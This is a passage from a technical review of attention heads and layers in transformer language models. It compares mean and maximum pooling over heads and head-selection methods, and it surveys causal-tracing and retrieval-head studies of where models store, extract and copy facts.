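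A trained classifier avoids this problem only if it has enough examples to learn which inputs to ignore. Popovič and Färber's probe, for example, did better with separate heads when it had five examples per relation, but better with the heads' combined output when it had only one. The same problem could explain why the biomedical classifier did worse with all layers than with layer 12.

Wang and colleagues' comparison is the only one between one layer and all layers that is known to have used a plain mean, so it is the most exposed to this effect. Running MAMA's search on each of BERT's 12 layers separately would avoid it.

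| Study | Model | How relations were read | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | BERT-base | Untrained search, heads averaged | Last layer beat the mean of all layers; no other single layer tested |
| Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2024) | BiomedBERT | Trained classifier, attention between the two entities | 12 |
| Chizhikova and colleagues (2022) | BERT | Trained classifiers, attention among both entities and the relation word | 4 and 10 |
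| Popovič and Färber (2026) | Llama 3, Qwen3 | Trained probes, contributions of separate heads | Layers not ranked |

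## What changes when heads are averaged, or only the strongest is kept?

Averaging the heads of a layer favors links that get high attention in several heads, while taking the maximum scores each link by its strongest head alone. The mean therefore works better when many heads carry the information about a relation, and the maximum when only one does. Wang and colleagues found the mean better for BERT-base's last layer, but they gave opposite reasons for this in their 2020 and 2022 papers. Several recent systems do neither and instead select a few heads or learn a weight for each head.

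### Mean and maximum in numbers

For a layer with *H* heads, the two reductions of the weight between token *i* and token *j* are

$$\text{mean}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^h_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{max}_{ij} = \max_{h}\,\alpha^h_{ij}$$

Each head's weights from token *i* add up to 1, so their means across heads also add up to 1 and are still shares of attention. Keeping only the largest weight for each token gives values that add up to more than 1 unless all heads have identical weights, so these values are not shares. Their sum reaches *H*, the number of heads, if each head gives all of its weight to a different token.

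Suppose that a layer has five heads and that MAMA's search, with a beam of one, has to choose the next word after "Dylan". The candidates are "was", "born" and a comma, which together receive all of the weight:

| | "was" | "born" | Comma | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four heads | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Fifth head | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
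| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.65 |

Averaging the heads selects "born", which four heads favour, while taking the maximum selects the comma because of a single head. MAMA's layer may well contain heads like that one, since BERT's deepest layers tend to favour full stops and commas.

If the labels "born" and "comma" are swapped, four heads give more weight to the comma, and only the fifth gives more to "born", the word that expresses the relation. The mean then selects the comma, by 0.41 to 0.38, while the maximum correctly selects "born" with 0.90. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, we can't tell from the weights alone whether to trust the mean or the maximum, and we also have to know which heads track relations.

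In the original example, the fifth head determines the maximum as soon as it gives the comma more than 0.50. With the mean, it could at most produce a tie, at 0.40 each, and only by giving the comma all of its weight.

Heads with extreme weights can dominate the mean, just as extreme layers can, so the result can differ from a majority vote. If eleven heads each give "born" 0.01 more weight than the comma, and the twelfth gives the comma 0.90 more than "born", the comma has the higher mean weight.

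Unlike averaging, taking the maximum also lets the weight for each link in a path come from a different head. One head might supply the weight from "Dylan" to "born", another the weight from "born" to "in", and a third the weight from "in" to "Minnesota". The path then gets a high score even though no single head gives large weights to all of its links.

### One result, two opposite reasons

Wang and colleagues observed that a token often attends strongly to a few specific tokens, but they interpreted this differently in 2020 and 2022. In 2020 they treated the strong attention as useful information and wrote that the mean does better because it is "more sensitive to such information". In 2022 they treated it as a distortion and wrote that the mean is "less sensitive to such biases".

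The arithmetic supports the 2022 version. If one of 12 heads raises its weight on a word by 0.12, the mean rises by 0.01. The maximum rises by the full 0.12 if that head already had the largest weight. The 2020 version is right only in the narrower sense that a change in any head affects the mean, whereas the maximum depends only on the strongest head. If several heads attend strongly to the same word, the mean is higher than if only one of them did, but the maximum is not.

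Averaging makes the result less sensitive to a single head, which helps only if that head usually gives the wrong relation, as the swapped example shows. Wang and colleagues did not test this in either paper, but they could have done so by running the search with each of the 12 heads separately. If one head did far better than the others, averaging would hide that difference.

### What removing heads shows

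Wang and colleagues cite *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) for their observation about strong attention. Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models by setting the heads' outputs to zero, and measured how much worse the models performed. They did not measure how heads distribute their attention over tokens or compare the mean with the maximum.

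Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model whose encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. They removed each of these 96 heads in turn and measured translation quality in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the score.

The other model was BERT-base, with extra training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Michel and colleagues also kept only the best head in one layer of this model at a time. Accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and by 0.12 points in the last layer, which MAMA uses. None of these changes was statistically significant. The translation model was less robust. Keeping only one head in the last layer that connects the output to the English sentence lowered its BLEU score by 13.56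 points, from about 36.

Michel and colleagues found that one head is often enough, but they kept the same head for every sentence. Taking the maximum is a very different operation because it can switch to a different head for every pair of words, so these results do not favour it.

The results don't clearly favour the mean either. A model may still perform well without a head because other heads do the same work, or because the head does nothing useful. Averaging combines several useful heads in the first case and adds noise in the second.

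Removing many heads together helps distinguish these cases. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each head's output, then removed them starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance dropped noticeably, and removing more made it fall sharply. Many heads that can be removed individually therefore can't all be removed at once, which suggests that they partly substitute for one another.

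This is some indirect support for averaging heads, but the task was to compare sentences, and the experiment removed the heads' whole outputs, including the value vectors. A head could matter for that task and still be useless for linking "Dylan" to "born".

### Specialised heads

Research on individual heads gives a clearer reason for caution about both averaging heads and keeping only the strongest. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, criticise earlier studies for looking only at the average or the maximum over heads, because they argue that both hide how much heads differ in importance and function.

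They studied translation models whose encoders have six layers of eight heads, and found three kinds of specialised head:

- Positional heads give their largest weight to the same neighbouring position, such as the next word, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads follow a grammatical relation clearly better than a rule that always picks the most common distance. In one English-Russian model, the best head found a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule.
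- A head in the first layer attends to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it gave its largest weight to one of the two rarest words in 83% of the sentences that contained a sufficiently rare word.

Voita and colleagues then attached a gate to each encoder head and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which closed the gates on the heads the model needed least. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the English-Russian model's score by only 0.15 BLEU points. In the version trained on subtitles, closing 44 lowered the score by 0.25 points. The gates on positional and syntactic heads were the last to close.

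These cuts are much larger than Michel and colleagues managed, probably because the remaining heads could adapt. As the number of heads shrank, some positional heads began to track grammar as well, so the other 38 heads were not necessarily idle in the original model.

Taking the maximum across heads tends to favor heads with high confidence, which Voita and colleagues define as the average size of a head's largest weight. Confident heads were generally also the important ones, but the most confident were largely positional, and every positional head averaged above 0.8. In a layer with a next-word head, the maximum would therefore usually select the next word, whatever it is. The maximum would also often pass over the rare-word head, which was the most important head in its layer but had low confidence.

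BERT-base's strongly positional heads are all in layers 1 to 8, so they can't explain why the maximum over heads did worse in MAMA's last layer. They would probably have worsened the results if the maximum had been taken over all layers.

### Selecting a few heads

The mean has its own problem with specialised heads. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing relevant to attend to, and a plain mean includes the weight it then places on irrelevant tokens. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, shows in a simplified setting that heads which do not focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones.

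An alternative is to choose heads by how well they do on a small set of labelled examples. Search is a good test because a language model can rank documents by how much attention each receives from the words of a question. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of combining heads in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*. The first adds up the attention of all heads, which ranks documents exactly as the mean would. The other two use only eight heads, chosen on 1,000 questions that each came with one relevant document and 49 similar but irrelevant ones.

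The simpler selection rule picks the heads that give the most attention to the relevant document. Tran and colleagues' own rule also considers the irrelevant documents:

$$S(h) = \frac{\exp(s_h(d^+)/t)}{\exp(s_h(d^+)/t) + \sum_{i}\exp(s_h(d_i^-)/t)}$$

Here *s_h(d)* is the attention that head *h* gives to document *d*, *d⁺* is the relevant document, the *dᵢ⁻* are the irrelevant ones, and *t* controls how much small differences count. If one head gives 0.30 to the relevant document and 0.28 to an irrelevant one, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.01, the simpler rule ranks the first head higher. With *t* = 0.1, the contrastive rule scores the first head 0.55 and the second 0.71, so it ranks the second higher because that head better distinguishes the two documents.

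The table shows average scores over 15 document collections. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. The search engine's original order scored 49.1.

| Model | All heads | Eight heads, simpler rule | Eight heads, contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
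| Qwen3 4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

In three of the four models, using all heads barely improved on the original order or made it worse. Using less than 1% of the heads worked better when a good rule selected them, but a poor rule can give worse results than using all heads. On Quora, a collection of near-duplicate questions, Qwen3 scored 71.3 with all heads, 61.0 with those selected by the simpler rule and 81.2 with those selected by the contrastive rule.

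Because the comparison pools heads from every layer, part of the gain may come from choosing better layers. The selected heads were mostly in the middle of the network, and Tran and colleagues could remove the last half of the layers with almost no loss. For this task, reading only the last layer would have missed the useful heads.

In *Re3Rank*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) use only two heads per model, which they selected on 800 labelled examples by the simpler criterion, attention to relevant documents. In Qwen3 models with 28 or 36 layers, these heads lie between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the way through the layers. The system ranks documents better than 11 competitors, but they also train the model and have it write out its reasoning first, so the system's success can't be credited to head selection alone.

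According to *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026), the useful heads can differ from one query to the next. This is a reason to choose heads for each query instead of using a fixed selection.

### When many heads share the work

Some results still favour averaging the heads. *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) uses attention weights to guide the training of a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The model correctly answered 53.7% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 when all heads were averaged, 53.0% when only heads that attend to nearby tokens were used, and 52.2% when only heads that attend to distant tokens were used. The difference between the first two results is only three or four problems. The last layer also did best, with 53.7% against 52.5% for a middle layer and 48.8% for the first. Wang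 and colleagues also averaged the heads and used the last layer.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that process both images and text, many heads move information from the image to the text. Removing heads one at a time did not reveal a single specialised head, so the study measures each head's contribution by removing many together. Taking the maximum across heads would be a poor choice for such a model, since it discards most of the heads involved.

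A weighted mean that gives more influence to heads with concentrated attention falls between the plain mean and the maximum. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) tested this in text classification, using entropy to measure how widely each head spreads its attention. Replacing the plain mean with the weighted one raised accuracy from 80.1% to 84.8% on news articles and from 81.5% to 85.0% on film reviews.

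Weighting each head in inverse proportion to its entropy needs no labelled examples for choosing heads, but it assumes that concentrated attention is informative. In the five-head example, the entropy is 1.04 nats for each of the first four heads and 0.39 for the fifth. The weighted mean is 0.17 for "was", 0.32 for "born" and 0.51 for the comma, so it wrongly ranks the comma highest, as the maximum does. This weighting would also favour heads that give nearly all of their attention to a separator.

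### Learning a weight for each head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let the model's behaviour decide which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a text influenced a model's answer. A part has influence if removing it makes the answer less likely. AT2 gives every head in every layer its own learned number θ and scores part *s* of the text as

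$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here *a(s)* is the attention that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to all tokens in *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If every θ is equal, the formula ranks the parts in the same order as the plain mean over all heads and layers. Training starts with equal θ. If all θ but one are zero, the formula reduces to a single head. It can't reproduce the maximum over heads, because the head with the most attention may differ from word to word.

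Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned these numbers from 2,000 texts with answers generated by the model. They made 32 altered versions of each text, blocking each source token with a probability of one half, and recorded how likely the original answer still was. The prediction for an altered version is the sum of the scores of the parts that remain. For example, if sentence A scores 0.6 and sentence B scores 0.1, the prediction is 0.7 with both and 0.6 with A alone. Training adjusts θ to make these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

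This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but has to be done only once. For a new text, AT2 only combines attention weights, which takes less than half the time of a single run. The direct alternative, removing parts of each new text and observing the effect, takes at least 32 runs per text for similar quality.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using 400 examples from each of six datasets. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring parts, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing parts at random. AT2 consistently did better than the plain mean on both measures and about as well as the direct method. The plain mean was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier work had found it nearly as good as the direct method for some other models.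 A way of reducing many heads to one score that works for BERT-base may therefore fail in GPT-2.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to give the length of a player's shortest field goal in an American football match. It answered 21 yards and listed all three of the player's goals. A head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the heads equally gives all three the same influence.

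Judging by the learned numbers, the useful heads are concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the network in the other two models. Numbers learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as numbers learned from the task itself, so they seem to reflect differences between heads that persist across tasks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the scores on HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages and only two are relevant. They kept only the passages with the highest scores and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by mean attention did.

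AT2 adds up separate scores for the parts of a text, so it can't represent interactions between them. If two sentences both state Dylan's birthplace, removing either one may change little, while removing both changes the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention serves every likely continuation, not only the one the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to words relevant to both.

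Unlike the methods for ranking documents, AT2 needs no human labels, because it learns from how the model responds when text is removed. It would therefore give a weight near zero to a head that reliably links "Dylan" to "born" but doesn't help predict which text influences the answer, although MAMA could make good use of that head.

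## Where in the network does a model retrieve a fact?

GPT-type models retrieve a stored fact in stages that span much of the network. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. Feed-forward sublayers in the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the last token of its name, and attention heads in later layers usually carry the answer to the end of the prompt. Facts that a model copies from its input instead pass through a small share of heads spread across many layers.

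This account comes from experiments that interfere with a model's computation, which are stronger evidence of what the model relies on than probes are.

### Causal tracing

To find out which hidden states carry a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing. The method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

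- The clean run processes the prompt normally and records every hidden state.
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
- The restored run repeats the corrupted run but puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

If the probability recovers, that hidden state carried information the model needs for its answer. The size of the recovery is called the indirect effect:

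$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If putting back one hidden state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.400.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Hidden states in the last layers at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its output there. The new finding was a group of important states much earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points.

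At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward sublayers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention sublayers. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Hase and colleagues point out that the method restores several neighbouring layers at once, so a peak marks a region of the network rather than an exact layer.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored an early hidden state but kept the feed-forward sublayers at that token at their corrupted output. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect. Keeping the attention sublayers at their corrupted output made no similar difference. The early states therefore seem to help only because the middle feed-forward sublayers process them further.

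Meng and colleagues concluded that these sublayers take in a subject's name and output memorised properties of the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they built ROME, an editing method that changes one matrix in a single feed-forward sublayer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

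### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows a large effect. Hase and colleagues tested this by applying ROME to 652 facts at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers.

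They also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing methods change these facts successfully in layers 4 to 9.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and the poor results at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%.

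Even so, a successful edit at layer 6 is not evidence that the model stored the fact there, because a strong new signal in the residual stream could override the old fact without changing where it is stored. This leaves the tracing result as the only support for Meng and colleagues' conclusion. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information.

### Blocking attention between tokens

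Tracing identifies important hidden states but not the path from the subject to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked for this path by blocking attention, because only attention moves information between tokens. They hid one chosen token from another with the kind of mask a GPT-type model uses to hide later tokens, which sets the attention weight between the two to zero.

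They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. Information blocked in one layer may pass in the next, so they blocked it in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle to upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and information about the subject later.

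Geva and colleagues then examined what the subject's hidden state contains by the time the last token draws on it. They applied the model's output step to that state and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure how much the state contains about a subject, they counted how many of the 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, leaving out common words.

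At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was only 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting vectors in GPT-2 XL, so the network adds most of this information. Removing the output of ten adjacent early feed-forward sublayers cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention sublayers in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

But a prompt asks for only one of these attributes. To see where the model selects it, Geva and colleagues applied the output step to what each sublayer adds at the last token. They counted an extraction whenever the top-ranked token was the model's final answer. These are the shares of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer of GPT-2 XL:

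| Sublayers | What the last token can attend to | Prompts with an extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Everything | 68.2% |
| Attention | Only itself and the last subject token | 44.4% |
| Attention | Everything except the words outside the subject | 31.5% |
| Attention | Everything except the subject | 30.2% |
| Attention | Only the first token of the prompt | 0% |
| Feed-forward | Everything | 31.3% |

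Extraction thus happens mainly, though not only, in the attention sublayers. These sublayers also make prominent an answer that was not prominent before. When an extraction occurred, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, but first in the attention sublayer's output.

Part of this selection comes from the heads' own parameters. What a head passes on from a token depends on the product of its value matrix and its output matrix, *W_VO*, which is fixed after training. With *E* as the matrix of the vocabulary's starting vectors, Geva and colleagues turned it into a table that links tokens with tokens:

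$$G = E^{\top} W_{VO}\, E$$

The row for a token shows which other tokens the head promotes when it attends to that token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among the top ten entries in a subject token's row. In GPT-2 XL, these links between subject and answer appeared in 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Some facts, or parts of them, therefore seem to be stored in the attention heads as well as in the feed-forward sublayers.

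The table is only an approximation, because a real head works on hidden states that earlier layers have already enriched. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that applying the output step to hidden states is less reliable in early layers. They doubt that this explains the rise in subject information, because the rise continues in the last few layers, where the method works better.

### One prompt, step by step

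Geva and colleagues illustrate the process with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Treating each word as one token, the steps are:

| Step | Token | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Music | Early feed-forward sublayers add information about Beats Music, including its link to Apple |
| Relation | by | Attention brings in information from "is owned", so the hidden state now reflects a question about an owner |
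| Extraction | by | In a higher layer, a head attends to "Music" and adds a vector that promotes "Apple" |

In the extraction step, the attention weight from "by" to "Music" would be large. This weight shows where the head reads, but no path of attention weights, like those MAMA follows, can lead to "Apple", because "Apple" is not in the prompt.

The weight also doesn't show which attribute the head extracts. Suppose two heads both give "Music" a weight of 0.8, but one head's matrices promote the owner and the other's promote the type of business. The heads contribute differently to the answer, but each has a weight of 0.8, and so does their average.

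### Do other models work the same way?

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated both kinds of experiment in English and ten other languages, leaving out languages in which a model got too few facts right. Two of the three models, XGLM and EuroLLM, are GPT-type. The third, mT5, has an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the answer.

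Tracing again pointed to feed-forward sublayers at the last subject token in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM. In all three models, information about the subject reached the last token mainly in later layers. The order of the steps was less clear, because the words outside the subject did not matter only in early layers. In XGLM, their influence was strongest early but remained important to the end, and in EuroLLM and mT5 it peaked twice, early and late.

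Extraction differed more. In XGLM and EuroLLM, late feed-forward sublayers often produced the answer in most languages, even when no earlier attention sublayer had. In English, attention did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2 XL. The role of attention heads in the original account may therefore partly reflect its English prompts.

Fierro and colleagues also transferred the last token's hidden state from an English prompt to a prompt in another language. They found that this state specifies both the relation and the language of the answer, and that the GPT-type models add the relation before the language. The subject's hidden state works across languages.

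*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. The GPT models and most of the Llama models relied mainly on early feed-forward sublayers at the last subject token. In the Qwen family, restoring early attention sublayers also had a large effect.

Their two follow-up tests gave conflicting results about the role of attention in Qwen. In the first, they fixed the output of the sublayers with the most concentrated restoration effects at its corrupted value. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced the restored effect by only 8.25% for attention sublayers, compared with 83.55% for feed-forward sublayers. But in the second test, when they completely removed the output of five adjacent early attention sublayers, the subject's hidden state lost much of its information about the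 subject.

Choe and colleagues trust the complete removal more, because information can bypass a single corrupted attention sublayer. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Early attention layers gather the pieces of a name at its last token, and without the full name a model can't retrieve facts about the thing named, wherever those facts are stored.

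Heads at the last token can read from the relation as well as the subject. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) distinguishes mover heads, which extract attributes from the subject, from relation heads, which attend to the words of the relation and promote answers that fit it. Mixture heads do both. In the Beats Music prompt, a relation head might attend to "owned" and promote company names in general. According to Popovič and Färber, recent research describes retrieval as the sum of contributions from the subject, the relation and the last token.

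*Beyond Importance* (2026) swapped the outputs of single sublayers between pairs of prompts in the smallest GPT-2. Swapping the attention output in the tenth of the 12 layers had about five times less effect when both prompts had the same subject, but having the same relation hardly changed the effect. That sublayer therefore seems to carry mainly information about the subject, as the original account predicts for late attention. The first feed-forward sublayer showed the opposite pattern, responding mainly to the relation.

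### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give the most detailed revision in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). First they froze the subject's hidden state after a given layer, so that later layers could still read it but not change it. On average, the models still gave the right answer when they froze the state after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

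Next they looked for the layers the subject must pass through before that point. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's hidden state through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers the states for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it did not need the skipped layers.

For most facts, retrieval required several layers. In Qwen, 78.6% of the routes skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama, where the average route skipped less than one layer. "Non-contiguous" therefore describes Qwen's routes better than Llama's.

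For about 80% of the facts in both models, Hochman and colleagues also found a second route through deeper layers, ending on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. They don't know whether a model uses this route when nobody interferes with the model. But its existence complicates every experiment that removes one part of a model, since a small effect may mean that another part has taken over.

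Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit can succeed at any step that the subject's hidden state has to go through, even if the model doesn't store the fact there.

### How do models copy facts from the text?

When the prompt states the fact, the model can take the answer directly from one of the prompt's tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that do this. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They checked that the model couldn't answer from memory.

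A head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token in the needle and the model outputs the same token. With *k* as the set of tokens in the needle and *g_h* as the tokens that head *h* copies, its retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called it a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73% never copied anything. Models that were trained further kept largely the same retrieval heads.

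Blocking the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every tested model's score for finding the needle to below 50 out of 100. Blocking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. With only some of the retrieval heads blocked, a model might give only part of the needle, mentioning the sandwich but not the park.

Blocking retrieval heads also hurt performance on more ordinary tasks, lowering a Mistral model's F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. It made little difference on three question sets when the model answered directly, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model answering from memory. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the same questions, it had to refer back to earlier text, and blocking the heads seriously hurt its performance.

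This supports a division between copying and remembering, but the three question sets do not test stored facts alone. One of them, GSM8K, consists of arithmetic word problems. If a model does poorly on these without written reasoning, its score cannot fall much further, whichever heads it uses.

Later work loosened the definition of a retrieval head. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that requiring strict copying may miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes "contextual heads", which control how much attention a model gives to relevant text. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Contextual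 heads were mainly in the middle and late layers, while retrieval heads were found throughout the network.

The active heads also change from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at some point. Blocking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than blocking a similar number of heads from a fixed list.

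That comparison favours the changing set, because Lin and colleagues chose which heads to block after the model had produced a token. They blocked the heads whose largest weight was on that same token, and a fixed list can't use this information. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a head by its average behaviour, since a head that rarely copies can be important for one particular word.

### Did the answer come from the text or from memory?

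Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect whether the model copied an answer from the text or gave it from memory.

To create the probe's training examples, they first tested whether a model could name a person, place or other entity from Wikipedia without seeing the passage about it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to answer from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. Each passage ended with a phrase such as "The country is called", and the probe received the model's hidden states as the model produced the answer.

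One linear probe used only the last layer, and another learned a weighted mixture of all layers. These are their F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, at the first token of the output:

| Model | Last layer only | Mixture of all layers | Layer with the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 16 of 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 19 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 21 of 28 |

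The last layer contains much of the information, but a linear mixture of layers scored nearly 8 points higher and gave almost no weight to layers above 24. At the last token of the entity's name, the best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96, and the linear mixture gave the most weight to layers 14 to 18.

A weakness of the design is that the examples from memory all involve entities the model has learned about, while those from the text involve entities it hasn't. A probe could learn to detect familiar entities instead of the source of the answer. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67.

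Brink and colleagues therefore tried cases where these cues would mislead the probe. When they paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, the linear probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't simply detect whether a passage is present. When the model knew the answer and the passage also stated it, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. A probe that only detected familiar facts would have attributed these answers to memory.

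The second result suggests that models usually copy when they can do either. But in those cases nobody knows the true source, so the 87.1% is the probe's estimate and not a measured rate of copying. The probe was also less reliable when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer word, scoring only 0.724.

Brink and colleagues examine hidden states, so their work does not show which attention heads are involved. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, presented in 2025, divides heads into in-context heads, which retrieve information from the prompt, and parametric heads, which store relations between entities.

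### Which layers does this favour?

The layers that supply a stored fact are different from the layers that read it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subject's hidden state is usually ready by about layer 5, but the last token can read it later. Attention in the later layers is the place to look for this reading. Finding the fact itself requires examining the feed-forward sublayers and the heads' value and output matrices, because attention weights don't show their contents in any layer.

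For a stated fact, the useful weights can be almost anywhere. *HeadMem* (2026), a system that uses retrieval heads to look things up in long texts, selects the 16 heads in Llama 3.1 8B that give the most attention to the answers. They begin in layer 2. The attention that matters in these studies often lies in the upper half of the network, but it is seldom limited to the last layer:

| Study | Model | Layers in the model | Attention that matters | Where it lies |
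|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 48 | Heads whose matrices link subject and answer | Mostly 24 to 45 |
| *Beyond Importance* | Smallest GPT-2 | 12 | Sublayer that carries subject information | 10 |
| Fierro and colleagues | mT5 | 24 in the decoder | Extraction from the encoded prompt | Peaks at 19 and 22 |
| *HeadMem* | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Heads that attend to stated answers | 2 to 27 |

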